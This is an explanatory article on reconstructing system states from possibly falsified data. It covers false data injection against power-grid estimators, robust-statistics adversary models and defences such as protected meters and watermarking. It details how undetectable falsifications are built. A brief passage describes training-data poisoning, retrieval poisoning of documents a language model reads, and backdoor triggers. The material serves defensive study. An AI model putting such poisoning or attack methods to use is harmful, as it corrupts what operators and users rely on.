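# Inference from false data: poisoned training sets, fabricated inputs, and consistency checks as a defence

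## Reconstructing a state from data that may be false

Inference from false data means working out facts that nobody can observe directly from measurements or reports that an interested party may have falsified. Grid operators face this problem when they compute the flows in their lines from meter readings, navigators when they compute a position from satellite signals, and inspectors when they reconstruct a country's past plutonium production from its records. The usual defence is a consistency check, which tests whether all the data could have come from a single set of facts. Control engineers, statisticians, machine-learning researchers and philosophers who study testimony have all asked, in different terms, how much protection such checks give.

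### State, measurement and redundancy

The state, written x, is the set of facts to be inferred. A measurement is any datum that depends on the state, such as a sensor reading, a ledger entry, a witness's report or a document. To infer the state from measurements, an analyst needs a measurement model, which is a rule that gives the data to expect for each possible state, and an estimator, which is a procedure that turns the data received into a guess about the state.

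Electric grids are a standard case. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) defines the state as the voltage angles at the nodes of the grid, and the measurements as the power readings that meters send to a control centre. In a simplified linear model of the grid, z = Hx + e, where z is the list of m readings, x is the list of n unknown voltage angles (m is at least n), e is the list of measurement errors, and H is a matrix of known coefficients. The usual estimator, weighted least squares, picks the state that minimises the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual readings, with more weight given to precise meters. The estimate is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W holds the reciprocal of each meter's error variance.

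In a simple example, two water pipes carrying 10 and 20 litres a second merge into a single outlet. Meter A measures the first flow, meter B the second and meter C the total, so the correct readings are 10, 20 and 30. The state is the two flows, x₁ and x₂, and the measurement model is A = x₁, B = x₂, C = x₁ + x₂.

Any two of the meters determine the state. A and B give it directly, and C combined with either one gives it by subtraction. If the plant had only A and B, every pair of readings would match some pair of flows, so a false reading would go unnoticed. With the third meter, the readings can contradict each other. For example, if A reads 10, B reads 20 and C reads 36, no pair of flows fits all three. Having more measurements than the state requires is called redundancy, and this plant has one extra measurement.

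Least squares still returns an answer for the readings 10, 20 and 36. With equal weights, it gives flows of 12 and 22 and a total of 34, so each reading differs from its estimate by 2. Most consistency checks are based on these differences, called residuals. If C, the meter on the total, was false, the estimator has spread its error to the two pipe flows, which the other meters had measured correctly.

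The redundancy in this example comes from a physical law, since water does not appear or vanish at the junction. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, apply the same rule to whole chemical plants. In a steady state, whatever enters a vessel without a reaction must also leave it, so each such vessel adds an equation that the readings must satisfy.

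A state is contested when someone gains from a wrong inference about it. If separate companies feed the two pipes and a buyer pays each of them by the litre, the second company profits from every litre that the buyer wrongly credits to it. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) describes a theft of this general kind on a computer model of a water network, in which the attacker draws water from a reservoir and alters the measurements to hide the loss. The paper also explains why passwords and encryption are not enough. They do not check whether the measurements fit the physical process, and they fail against insiders with valid access, who can send false readings that are correctly signed.

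### Errors that averaging removes and errors that it leaves

Data can be wrong without any dishonesty. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part of the error that varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and notes that its expected value is generally assumed to be zero. Averaging works because of that assumption. If meter A's readings scatter independently around the true value of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the average of N readings has a standard deviation of 1/√N, or 0.1 for a hundred readings.

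JCGM defines systematic error, or bias, as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. If the true value is 10 and meter A always reads 2 too high, the average of its readings settles on 12. More readings make that average more precise but no closer to 10. An operator can subtract the bias only if they know it.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India with the government's records from May to September 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 37 percentage points on average. The smaller survey, with a median of 2,700, had a wider margin of error but overstated the share by 14 points.

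Malfunction is less regular than bias. A meter may stick at one value or drop to zero. Tamhane and Mah group malfunctioning and miscalibrated instruments together with undiscovered leaks as "gross errors", meaning errors whose expected value is not zero. Plants typically record data every one to five minutes, and engineers may average them over an hour. Averaging reduces the random error but not the gross error. A leak is unusual in this group because all three meters in the pipe example could be reading correctly while 3 litres a second escape at the junction. The readings would still contradict one another, because the measurement model wrongly assumes that the junction is tight. A contradiction therefore does not prove that any of the data are false.

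Deliberate falsification differs from all of these because the false values can depend on everything else. A broken meter's errors don't depend on the readings of its neighbours, but a person who falsifies two meters can choose readings that agree with each other and pass the test. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, point out that the standard tools of control engineering do not fit this case. Some of those tools assume that disturbances stay within a known bound and others that they follow a known probability law, but an adversary need not satisfy either assumption.

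### Where false data enter

NIST (2025), the United States standards agency, classifies attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the stage at which they occur. During training, an adversary may poison a model by inserting or modifying the examples it learns from. Once the model is in use, an adversary may alter its inputs. The same distinction applies to inference in general, where an adversary may also invent whole sources.

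Poisoned training data can corrupt the measurement model. Suppose that the plant's operator does not know how the outlet reading depends on the flows in the two pipes and learns the rule from old logs, which the second company has doctored. The learned rule might be C = x₁ + 1.2x₂. For pipe readings of 10 and 20, this rule predicts an outlet reading of 34, so the consistency check rejects the honest reading of 30 and accepts a false reading of 34.

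Fabricated inputs corrupt the evidence but leave the model intact, as when a model applies a correct rule to a wrong meter reading. Inputs also include the documents a language model looks up while answering a question, and planting false ones is called retrieval poisoning. Some attacks need to tamper with both the training data and the inputs. In a backdoor attack, as NIST describes it, the attacker puts a hidden pattern into the training examples and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the wrong output.

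Invented sources can make false data appear to be independently confirmed. Suppose the honest outlet meter C reads 30, and an adversary registers two more outlet meters that exist only as network addresses and both report 36. The median of the three readings is then 36, even though nobody has tampered with an honest meter. The median rule fails because it assumes that three readings come from three instruments. Any defence that tolerates a fixed share of false data fails in the same way if the adversary can increase its share at will.

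### What a threat model must state

A claim that an inference is secure means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the adversary can do and know. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) describes an attacker of a control system by its knowledge of the system, its ability to read data in transit and its ability to disrupt that data. A threat model for inference in general must specify four things.

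Reconstruction methods assume a limit on how much of the data the adversary controls. Control theorists usually fix a number q, the largest number of measurements that the adversary can falsify. Statisticians usually fix a corruption fraction ε, the share of a sample that the adversary controls. If at most one of three meters can be false, q = 1 and ε = 1/3. Fawzi and colleagues assume almost nothing beyond q. They let the false values be any real numbers, but they keep the set of attacked sensors fixed because capturing a sensor takes long compared with the time the estimator needs. The limit may also have to cover actuators, the valves and motors that act on the process. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews work that mostly assumes the attacker can alter either the sensors or the actuators, but not both. A fully informed attacker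 who can alter both can change the process and mask the change, and such attacks are provably undetectable.

It also matters whether the adversary can delete data as well as add them. In the pipe example, suppressing meter C's reading removes all the redundancy, so a false reading of 26 from meter B contradicts nothing. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give an example in which deletion alone destroys all information about the mean. In their distribution, the mean, x, occurs with probability ε and no other value ever repeats. With honest data, one can find the mean by drawing samples until a value repeats. An adversary who can remove a share ε of the sample can delete the copies of x.

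The third matter is how much the adversary knows about the model. Liu and colleagues stress that their attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and which normally only the control centre has. Theorists nevertheless tend to assume full knowledge. Pasqualetti and colleagues assume an omniscient attacker who sees the true state at every moment and has unlimited computing power, and Anand and colleagues call full knowledge a useful worst-case benchmark. This assumption is sound for judging defences, because a defence that withstands the best-informed attacker also withstands the others, but it is less sound for judging danger, since an attack that requires omniscience may never happen.

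The last question is whether the adversary sees the honest data before choosing the false data. The two most common contamination models in robust statistics differ on this and on whether the adversary can delete data. In Huber's model (1964), each datum comes from the honest distribution X with probability 1 − ε and from a distribution N, which the adversary chooses, with probability ε, so the sample follows the mixture (1 − ε)X + εN. The adversary may know X and the estimator, but it must choose N before the sample is drawn, and it can only add points. In the strong contamination model, as Diakonikolas and Kane define it, the adversary inspects n honest samples, removes up to εn of its choice, and replaces them with arbitrary points, where ε is below one half. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) also lists two advantages of this adversary over Huber's,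 which are that it sees the sample and that it can modify points as well as add them.

Suppose a thousand readings of meter A are scattered around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, ε is 5 per cent, and every false reading is 12, which would not look suspicious. Under Huber's model, about fifty of the readings are false, and the average rises to about 10.1. A strong adversary replaces the fifty lowest honest readings, and the average rises to about 10.2. The error is twice as large because the adversary chooses which honest readings to remove.

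*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) compares the strong adversary, which sees the data before corrupting it, with an "oblivious" one that must commit before the data are drawn. To estimate the mean of d-dimensional normal data to within α, the analyst needs about d/α² samples against either adversary. Seeing the data does help the adversary when the analyst only has to decide whether the mean is zero or at least α away from zero. When d is very large, this task takes about dε³/α⁴ samples against the oblivious adversary and dε²/α⁴ against the strong one. At ε = 1 per cent that is roughly a hundredfold difference, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper therefore mentions keeping training data secret as a possible partial defence, but it also gives strong evidence that the gap closes if the analyst can use only algorithms that run in reasonable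 time.

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, then proved a general limit on how much it helps to hide the data from the adversary. Any procedure that works on n samples against an oblivious adversary can be adapted to work against one that sees the data. The analyst collects a much larger sample, which the adversary inspects and corrupts, and then runs the procedure on n points picked from it at random. Because the adversary does not know which points will be picked, seeing the sample no longer gives it an advantage. The sample size that the proof requires grows with the fourth power of n, and Blanc and Valiant show that for some tasks a polynomial increase is unavoidable. For the simpler task of deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that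 the two adversaries require comparable sample sizes after a small adjustment to ε. Hiding the data is thus a weak defence for most of the tasks studied, and an analyst who is unsure what the adversary can see can assume that it sees everything and collect more data.

### Detection, location and recovery

An analyst facing possibly false data may want to detect that something is false, identify which data are false, or recover the true state despite the errors. In the pipe example, the analyst can do the first but not the other two. Readings of 10, 20 and 36 from meters A, B and C cannot all be right, because the first two should add up to the third. But the analyst cannot tell whether the true flows through A and B are 16 and 20, which would mean meter A is wrong, 10 and 26, which would mean B is wrong, or 10 and 20, which would mean C is wrong.

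Pasqualetti and colleagues define detection and identification formally. Their monitor returns a yes or no and a set of components. It detects an attack if it returns yes, and it identifies the attack if the set is exactly the set of attacked components. If no monitor can detect an attack, none can identify it, because nothing distinguishes it from the absence of an attack. Some attacks can be detected but not identified, as in the pipe example. Locating faulty measurements is also hard in practice. Tamhane and Mah describe a scheme that, after an alarm, deletes groups of suspect measurements and tests the rest again. The group whose deletion gives the best fit can include sound measurements and leave out faulty ones.

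Fawzi and colleagues say that an estimator corrects q errors if it returns the true state for every possible state, every set of at most q attacked sensors and every choice of false values. This definition doesn't mention detection, but in their noise-free setting recovering the state also locates the false readings, because they are the ones that differ from what the true state predicts. With noisy data, an estimate can be close to the truth even when the false readings can't be identified. In the sample of a thousand readings, the median stays within about 0.13 of the true flow, sampling noise aside, wherever the adversary puts its fifty values. Yet nobody can tell which of the readings near 12 are false, because an uncompromised meter produces some of those as well. Diakonikolas and Kane call this the key difficulty in high dimensions, where false points can shift the mean a long way even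 though none of them can be singled out.

Power engineers have traditionally pursued the three aims in sequence. Liu and colleagues recount that the early methods test for bad measurements, remove the one with the largest normalised residual, estimate again and repeat until the test passes. If the first test raises no alarm, the procedure stops and keeps the estimate, even if it is wrong. Estimators built for recovery don't depend on an alarm, but they need a limit on q or ε in advance.

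## What a consistency check tests and what it cannot see

Power engineers traditionally look for false readings only after an alarm, so their protection depends on which falsifications set it off. The standard consistency check measures how far the readings lie from the nearest set of readings that the measurement model allows. It detects only disagreement among the readings, so it misses an adversary who falsifies enough meters in the right proportions to keep the readings consistent.

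### The residual test

The standard test starts from the residual of the weighted least-squares estimate, z − Hx̂. The analyst squares each entry, divides it by the variance of that meter's error, and adds up the results to get J. The test raises an alarm if J exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is based on assuming that errors in unfalsified meter readings are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. J then follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the distribution of the sum of m − n independent squared standard normal variables. The degrees of freedom are m − n rather than m because fitting n values to make the residual small absorbs n of the m directions in which the errors can vary. The analyst picks a false-alarm rate, often 5 per cent, and sets the threshold so that J exceeds it at that rate when the readings are unfalsified.

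In the pipe example m is 3 and n is 2, so J has one degree of freedom and the 5 per cent threshold is 3.84. Suppose that each meter's error has a standard deviation of 1 and, for simplicity, that the untampered readings are exactly right. The true flows are 10 and 20, and someone changes meter A's reading from 10 to 16. For the readings 16, 20 and 30, the estimated flows are 14 and 18, which predict readings of 14, 18 and 32. The residuals are 2, 2 and −2, and J is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Untampered readings would produce a value that large about once in two thousand times, so the operator can be confident that something is wrong.

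With only one redundant meter, the residuals depend only on the amount d by which A + B differs from C, so they do not show which meter is false. They are d/3, d/3 and −d/3, and J is d²/3.

In larger systems the residuals differ from meter to meter, and engineers use a second test on the largest normalised residual (the residual divided by its standard deviation). Liu, Ning and Reiter report that this test works well for isolated errors but not for correlated ones, which can cause an accurate meter to have the largest residual.

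A sum over the whole grid is also insensitive to small falsifications. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) uses a model grid with 591 measurements and 235 state variables, so J has 356 degrees of freedom. Unfalsified data give a J of 356 on average, and the 5 per cent threshold is 401. A falsification must therefore add about 45 to J to have an even chance of raising an alarm, compared with about 4 in the pipe example.

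### Falsehoods that fit the model

Now suppose the adversary controls two meters and reports 16 on meter A and 36 on meter C. Meter B reads 20, and 16 + 20 = 36, so the estimated flows are 16 and 20, every residual is zero, and J is zero. The first estimate is wrong by 6 litres a second, yet the data fit together better than genuine readings usually do.

Liu, Ning and Reiter proved the general result in 2009. They write a falsification as a vector a that the attacker adds to the honest readings, and show that the residual test cannot detect it if a = Hc for some nonzero vector c. The new estimate is

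x̂ₐ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate moves by exactly c and the residual does not change, so the false readings pass whenever the unaltered ones would have. In the pipe example, c = (6, 0) and a = (6, 0, 6). Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2016), in *False Data Injection on State Estimation in Power Systems*, write the change in the residual as (I − K)a, where K = H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW is the matrix that turns readings into predicted readings. This is zero only when a has the form Hc, so any other falsification changes the residual.

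Three meter readings, A, B and C, define a point in three-dimensional space, and the readings that satisfy A + B = C form a plane. The residual measures the distance between the point and the plane. An adversary can move the point any distance parallel to the plane without changing the residual.

Because z = Hx + e, the false readings are z + Hc = H(x + c) + e, which are exactly the readings that uncompromised meters would send if the true state were x + c. No test that uses only the readings and the measurement model can distinguish the two situations, even with a better estimator or a stricter threshold. To detect the attack, an analyst needs other information, such as readings from a meter that the adversary cannot reach, a fact about the system that the adversary does not know, or experience of which states are likely.

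### How many meters an undetectable attack takes

Liu, Ning and Reiter assume that the attacker knows H and can alter the readings of some meters. An undetectable attack then exists if some nonzero c makes Hc zero at every meter the attacker cannot alter. They prove that such a c always exists if the attacker controls more than m − n meters, whichever ones they are. Keeping the residual unchanged imposes m − n independent equations on the false values, and such equations always have a nonzero solution when there are more unknowns than equations. In the pipe example m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough.

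The largest system tested, the IEEE 300-bus system (a bus is a node of the grid), has 1,122 meters and a state of 300 variables, so the guarantee begins at 823 meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to falsify needs far fewer, because the voltage angle at one node affects only the meters at that node, at its neighbours and on the lines between them. If the attack shifts only that angle, most entries of Hc are zero.

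Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated attacks on five standard test systems with between 9 and 300 nodes. In all five, four meters were enough to introduce some undetectable error. Changing one chosen variable to a specific wrong value in the 300-node system took about 10 of the 1,122 meters in most cases. It never took more than 27 if the attacker could disturb other variables, and took fewer than 40 if all the others had to keep their correct values. Falsifying ten variables at once, with the others untouched, took between 55 and 140 meters.

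Random access is much less useful to an attacker. When the attacker had access to a random 30 per cent of the meters, an undetectable attack existed in about 60 per cent of the trials on the 300-bus system and about 10 per cent of those on the 118-bus system. Total redundancy is thus a poor guide to a system's security. The 300-bus system has 822 more measurements than it needs, but few of them relate to any particular node.

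An attacker can profit from a false state estimate. Deng and colleagues describe electricity markets in which the price at each node depends on which lines appear congested in the estimated state. In one line of research they survey, a trader buys power at one node, sells it at another, and then falsifies the apparent flows to move the prices in the trader's favour.

Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledged practical limits on their attack. The attacker must know the grid's current layout and either tamper with meters in guarded substations or alter the data before the control centre uses them. Experienced operators may also notice that the results look odd. The 2009 version of the paper warned that errors could grow in later stages of grid control and end in large blackouts. The 2011 version concluded that the attacks are strictly limited by real-world constraints and pose no immediate threat to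 power grids. It added that attacks relying on the linear model might have less effect on large systems, where the model becomes inaccurate.

### Falsifications below the threshold

An adversary who cannot make the data fit exactly can still exploit the tolerance that the test allows for honest error. If τ is the largest length of residual that passes, a falsification a passes whenever some c satisfies

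‖a − Hc‖ ≤ τ − ‖z − Hx̂‖.

This follows from the triangle inequality, since the length of the new residual is at most the length of the old one plus the length of the part of a that does not fit.

An adversary who controls only meter A in the pipe example might change its reading from 10 to 13. J is then 3²/3 = 3, which is below 3.84, and the estimated flows are 12 and 19. If the honest readings are exact, the largest change that passes the check is about 3.4, which shifts the estimate of the first flow by about 2.3. With realistic meter errors, detection depends partly on chance, and a change of 3 would trigger the alarm about 40 per cent of the time. The operator can detect smaller changes by averaging, because honest readings of A + B − C scatter around zero whatever the flows are. Over a hundred sets of readings, the average discrepancy has a tenth of the usual scatter, so adding a constant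 0.34 to meter A's readings is enough to reach the threshold. Averaging doesn't help detect the pair of false readings 16 and 36, because their discrepancy is zero every time.

The damage an adversary can do therefore depends on whether an exact fit is possible. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that if the controlled meters permit some nonzero Hc, the error in the estimate has no upper limit. Otherwise, the error has a maximum proportional to the unused tolerance. That maximum can still be large. In simulations where the attacker controlled a random tenth of the meters, the average maximum was at most 0.7 for every variable in the 118-bus system but reached 8.5 for some variables in the 300-bus system.

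In *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2025) prove a similar guarantee for a process that changes over time. They assume that at most q sensors are false and that the state could still be determined if any q sensors were removed. Under those conditions, a small residual guarantees that the estimate is close to the true state, though it does not prove that nobody is attacking. Correcting the false readings takes more redundancy. The guarantee limits the size of the error but not how long it lasts, so an adversary who stays within the tolerance can let small errors build up, as in the slow falsification of a vehicle's position.

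### Attacks on nonlinear models

Real power flows depend nonlinearly on the state. The full measurement model is z = h(x) + e, where h is the set of nonlinear equations relating the state to the readings, and the analyst finds the least-squares estimate by repeated approximation. Undetectable attacks exist in this model too, and Deng and colleagues give the form a = h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). The state x̂ + c then fits the false readings exactly as well as x̂ fitted the honest ones, so the least-squares residual cannot be larger than before.

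The nonlinear model is harder to attack in one respect, because the attacker must know the grid's current state to compute h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂). In the linear model, a = Hc is the same in every state. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) shows that the attacker needs to know the current state only within a small area around the target, and can estimate it from the readings in that area. In the paper's simulations on a 24-node system, such attacks could overload a transmission line while the apparent demand for power shifted only moderately. Finding the most damaging attack is harder than finding one that passes the check, and *Leveraging Convex Relaxation to Identify the Feasibility* (2025) describes it as a challenging nonlinear optimisation problem.

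An attacker might also use the linear formula against a nonlinear estimator, although the fit will be imperfect. Liang and colleagues note that the test detects such an attack if c is too large. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010), Teixeira, Dán and colleagues tested how large an error could get past real control-room software. They ran the software on a simulated network of 27 nodes and tried to falsify the power flow on a line with a nominal value of 260 megawatts (MW). When they changed only the meter on that line, the software accepted an error of 20 MW but detected and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30 MW. They then changed seven measurements together, in proportions from a crude linear model that ignored the current state of the grid. This attack passed with an error of 150 MW, more than half the line's nominal value, and the estimated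 flow came within 3 MW of the false reading.

At 200 MW the estimator failed to find any solution, which would have alerted an operator. There was a sign of trouble already at 150 MW, in the analysis that control centres run on the estimated state to predict what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. It produced 27 warnings, compared with 2 for genuine data, because the false state fitted the readings but was unusual for the grid. The experiment only partly supports the caveat about linear models, because the crude model was good enough to produce very large errors on this network.

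### Protecting a basic set of meters

The most direct defence is to protect some meters from the adversary with guards, tamper-proof communication or stronger authentication. A basic set is a smallest set of measurements that determines the state by itself, and it has n members. Deng and colleagues report a result by Bobba and others that protecting a basic set is necessary and sufficient for detecting every attack of the form a = Hc, so this defence requires protecting at least n meters.

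An undetectable attack must leave the protected meters' readings unchanged, so its c must satisfy Hₚc = 0, where Hₚ contains the rows of H for those meters and c is a column vector. If the protected meters determine the state, the only solution is c = 0, which means there is no attack. If they do not, some nonzero c satisfies the equation, and an adversary who controls all the other meters can use it.

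In the pipe example, any two of the three meters are a basic set. Protecting only the outlet meter C guarantees the total but not its division between the companies. The adversary can report 4 on meter A and 26 on meter B, which still add up to 30, moving 6 litres a second from one company's account to the other's. Power grids have the same weakness. Deng and colleagues describe attacks that don't alter the well-guarded readings of power stations but shift apparent demand from some nodes to others, with the total unchanged.

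Cost limits this defence. In the 300-bus system, operators must secure all 300 meters in a basic set, out of 1,122 in total. Operators who cannot afford that can secure the meters whose protection makes attacks hardest, but some undetectable attacks will remain possible. Adding unprotected meters also makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Teixeira and colleagues calculated how many measurements an attacker would have to falsify to reach each target in their network. About a third of the targets required only three or four. Installing every possible meter raised the numbers, but every target that had been open to an undetectable attack remained so.

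Operators can also use phasor measurement units, which measure the voltage angle at a node directly and time-stamp it using GPS. Each unit that the operator can trust reduces by one the number of other meters that need protection. The time stamp is their weakness, because an adversary can imitate GPS signals.

A protected basic set is a trusted anchor in the strictest sense, because the operator could compute the state from it alone. The other meters add precision and provide backup when a meter fails. The consistency check protects the result by comparing their readings with data already known to be genuine.

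### Changing the system and marking its signals

An operator can also change the measurement matrix H without telling the adversary, instead of securing the meters. Engineers call this moving target defence, the subject of *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025). A falsification a = Hc passes the check under the old matrix, but under the new matrix H′ it passes only if it can also be written as H′c′ for some c′.

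Suppose the plant's operator secretly opens a valve that diverts half of the first pipe's flow before it reaches the outlet meter. The model for that meter is now C = 0.5x₁ + x₂, and the untampered readings are 10, 20 and 25. An adversary who does not know about the valve adds 6 to meters A and C as before, which gives 16, 20 and 31. The first two readings now imply 28 at the outlet, so J is 3²/2.25 = 4, just above the threshold. With a smaller diversion, the mismatch would have been too small to trigger the alarm. An adversary who adds 6 to meters B and C instead still goes undetected, because the valve did not change the relation between the second flow and the outlet. The resulting readings of 10, 26 and 31 fit the new model exactly.

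Teixeira and colleagues prove a related result for grids. If a change in the lines does not affect the flow measurements that an attack falsifies, an attack that was undetectable before the change stays undetectable. The operator must therefore make changes throughout the grid that are large enough to exceed the noise, although the grid's layout is designed to deliver power rather than to detect attacks. These changes also stay secret for only a limited time. *A Review of Detection, Evolution, and Data Reconstruction Strategies* (Bo, 2025) describes a method attackers could use to infer a grid's layout and parameters from its data, though only after long observation.

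The secret can also be in the control signals. Some attackers replace live readings altogether instead of adding errors to them, for example by recording the readings from a normal day and replaying them while they interfere with the plant. The recording passes the consistency check because its readings were accurate when they were made. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a defence against such replays in 2009, which became the basis of physical watermarking. The operator adds a small random signal to the control commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. If the operator varies the pump on the first pipe by a random half litre a second, a replay of last week's readings from meters A and C will not follow those variations as live readings would.

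The variation in this example is smaller than the meter error, so the operator needs many readings to recognise it. A stronger signal requires fewer readings but disturbs the process more. Watermarking also fails against an adversary who adds Hc to the live readings, because the sum still contains the response to the secret signal. An adversary who can read the commands and knows how the plant behaves can calculate the correct response and forge it. Watermarking works only on a process the operator can act on, so it cannot authenticate past records.

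### Detectors that learn from data

An undetectable attack fits the measurement model, but the state it implies may be unusual, like the one that set off 27 warnings in the control-room experiment. Past data show which states are usual. Deng and colleagues describe an early statistical detector by Kosut and others that combines current readings with prior information about likely states. Later researchers have trained machine-learning models to separate normal readings from falsified ones.

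These detectors can be very good at recognising the attacks they were trained on but poor at recognising others. Liu, Wu and Liu trained three kinds of classifier on normal readings and on attacks of the Hc type that shifted one or two state variables by 5 per cent. They scored the classifiers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. All three scored at least 0.96 on the familiar attacks. They were then tested on six sets of fake readings, which neural networks had generated using three methods on each of two model grids. One classifier scored zero on all six sets, another scored zero on four, and the best scored between 0.52 and 0.69.

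Attackers who use generated readings do not need to know H, which weakens one of the caveats about undetectable attacks. They need past readings from the grid, so that the network can learn the relations that H describes, and the ability to replace the live data. The ordinary residual test caught at most 5 per cent of the generated readings, about the same as its false-alarm rate on genuine data.

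Liu, Wu and Liu found that the fake readings can be detected because they fit too well. Each generator is trained to minimise the average squared error of its readings, and the prediction that does this is an average. Random meter error is unpredictable, so it largely disappears from the average, and the generated readings agree with each other more closely than real ones do. On the smaller grid, the median J was 40 for real readings and between 2 and 10 for fake ones. On the larger grid, it was 355 for real readings and between 8 and 16 for fake ones.

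The remedy is to raise an alarm when J is either too large or too small. This two-sided test caught between 89 and 99 per cent of the fakes and raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of honest readings. Standard outlier detectors did no better than chance on the same residuals, because they flag data far from the norm and these fakes are too close to it. The two-sided test needs ample redundancy. With a single redundant meter, as in the pipe example, honest readings often add up almost exactly by chance, so only a long run of perfect agreement would be suspicious.

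The two-sided test caught only 70 to 88 per cent of the fakes when the meter errors were not normally distributed or were correlated with each other. The study does not consider attackers who know about the test. Such an attacker could presumably pass it by putting realistic noise back into the fakes. The test also cannot detect the original attack, which adds Hc to live readings. This preserves the real meter error, so J is neither too large nor too small.

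Bo's review lists further problems with learned detectors: their decisions are hard to interpret, attacks are rare in the training data, and the detectors need time to update when the structure of the grid changes. This delay is a problem for moving target defence, which changes the structure on purpose. Finding the false readings after an alarm is even harder. Irfan, Sadighian and colleagues (2023), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, reviewed more than forty studies of detection and location, and concluded that the methods for locating attacks need heavy computation and are difficult to apply to large grids. Bo points out that control centres often discard the affected readings and that, even when these are correctly identified, discarding many of them can leave too few measurements to determine the state of that part of the grid.

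## How much redundancy is needed to recover the true state

An operator who discards false readings after an alarm must know which ones are false and have enough genuine ones left to determine the state. Whether this is possible depends on how many readings would differ between one possible state and another. The counting is simplest when genuine readings are exact, and noise adds a margin of error.

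### The distance between states

Let d be the smallest number of measurements that must change for data that exactly fit one state to exactly fit another. In the linear model, two states that differ by c predict readings that differ by Hc. So d is the smallest number of nonzero entries that Hc can have when c is not zero.

A consistency check detects any falsification of up to d − 1 readings. The altered data cannot fit the true state, because some readings are false, or any other state, because that would take at least d changes. An adversary who controls the right d meters can make the data fit another state exactly, so the attack is undetectable.

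The true state can be recovered, whichever meters are false and whatever they report, exactly when the number of false readings, q, is less than d/2. The method is to choose the state that disagrees with the fewest readings. The true state disagrees with at most q of them. If another state also disagreed with at most q, the two states would predict different readings at no more than 2q meters. This is impossible when 2q is less than d, because any two states differ at d or more meters.

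Suppose 2q is at least d, and two states have predictions that differ at only d meters. If half of those meters match one state and the rest match the other, rounding if d is odd, then each state explains the data with at most q false readings, and no method can tell which is true. *On Redundant Observability* (2018) states that q errors can be corrected in a system exactly when 2q errors can be detected.

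Engineers use the same arithmetic in error-correcting codes. A sender adds redundant symbols so that any two valid messages differ in at least d places, and the receiver picks the valid message nearest to what arrived. Fawzi and colleagues note that their condition for recovering a state, applied to a single moment, is the standard definition of an error-correcting code over the real numbers. Unlike a code designer, who chooses the redundancy, a plant operator mostly has to accept what the pipes and meters provide.

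With n unknowns and m meters, d can also be no more than m − n + 1, because for any n − 1 meters, some nonzero c makes Hc zero at all of them. For the 300-node grid, with 1,122 meters, this bound would allow a d of 823, enough to correct 411 false readings. But Liu, Ning and Reiter found undetectable attacks on that grid that used only four meters, so its d is at most 4 and no method can be guaranteed to correct more than one false reading.

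### One lie and two lies among five meters

With one meter on each pipe and one on the outlet, d is 2. Changing only the first flow affects two meters, and so does shifting water from one pipe to the other. The operator of that plant could therefore detect one false reading but not correct it.

A second meter on each pipe gives the operator five readings, A₁, A₂, B₁, B₂ and C. A change in the first flow alters A₁, A₂ and C, a change in the second alters B₁, B₂ and C, and a shift of flow from one pipe to the other alters all four pipe readings but not C. Any change in the true flows therefore alters at least three readings, so the operator can detect up to two false readings or correct one.

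Suppose the true flows are 10 and 20 and A₁ falsely reports 16, so the readings are 16, 10, 20, 20 and 30. Flows of 10 and 20 disagree with only one meter. Every other state disagrees with at least two; flows of 16 and 20, for example, disagree with A₂ and C. Choosing the state with the fewest disagreements therefore recovers the true flows exactly. Least squares does not, because it spreads the 6-litre error over all the meters and gives flows of 12.25 and 19.25.

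If both meters on the first pipe falsely report 16, the readings are 16, 16, 20, 20 and 30. Flows of 16 and 20 disagree only with the outlet meter, while the true flows of 10 and 20 disagree with both meters on the first pipe. Choosing the flows that disagree with the fewest meters therefore gives the wrong answer and rejects the outlet reading, which is correct.

The traditional procedure, deleting the reading with the largest normalised residual, leads to the same mistake. With a standard deviation of 1 for each meter, J is 18, above the 5 per cent threshold of 7.8, so the operator gets an alarm. The outlet meter has the largest normalised residual, 4.2 against 1.9 for each of the others. Once the operator deletes its reading, the remaining four fit perfectly, but the estimate of the first flow moves from 14.5 to 16, further from the true value of 10.

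The five meters can be used to detect two false readings or to correct one. If two readings are false, a procedure designed to correct one will sometimes produce a set of readings that is consistent but wrong. An operator who thinks two meters might be false should therefore treat a failed consistency check only as a warning and not use it to correct the readings.

### Systems that change over time

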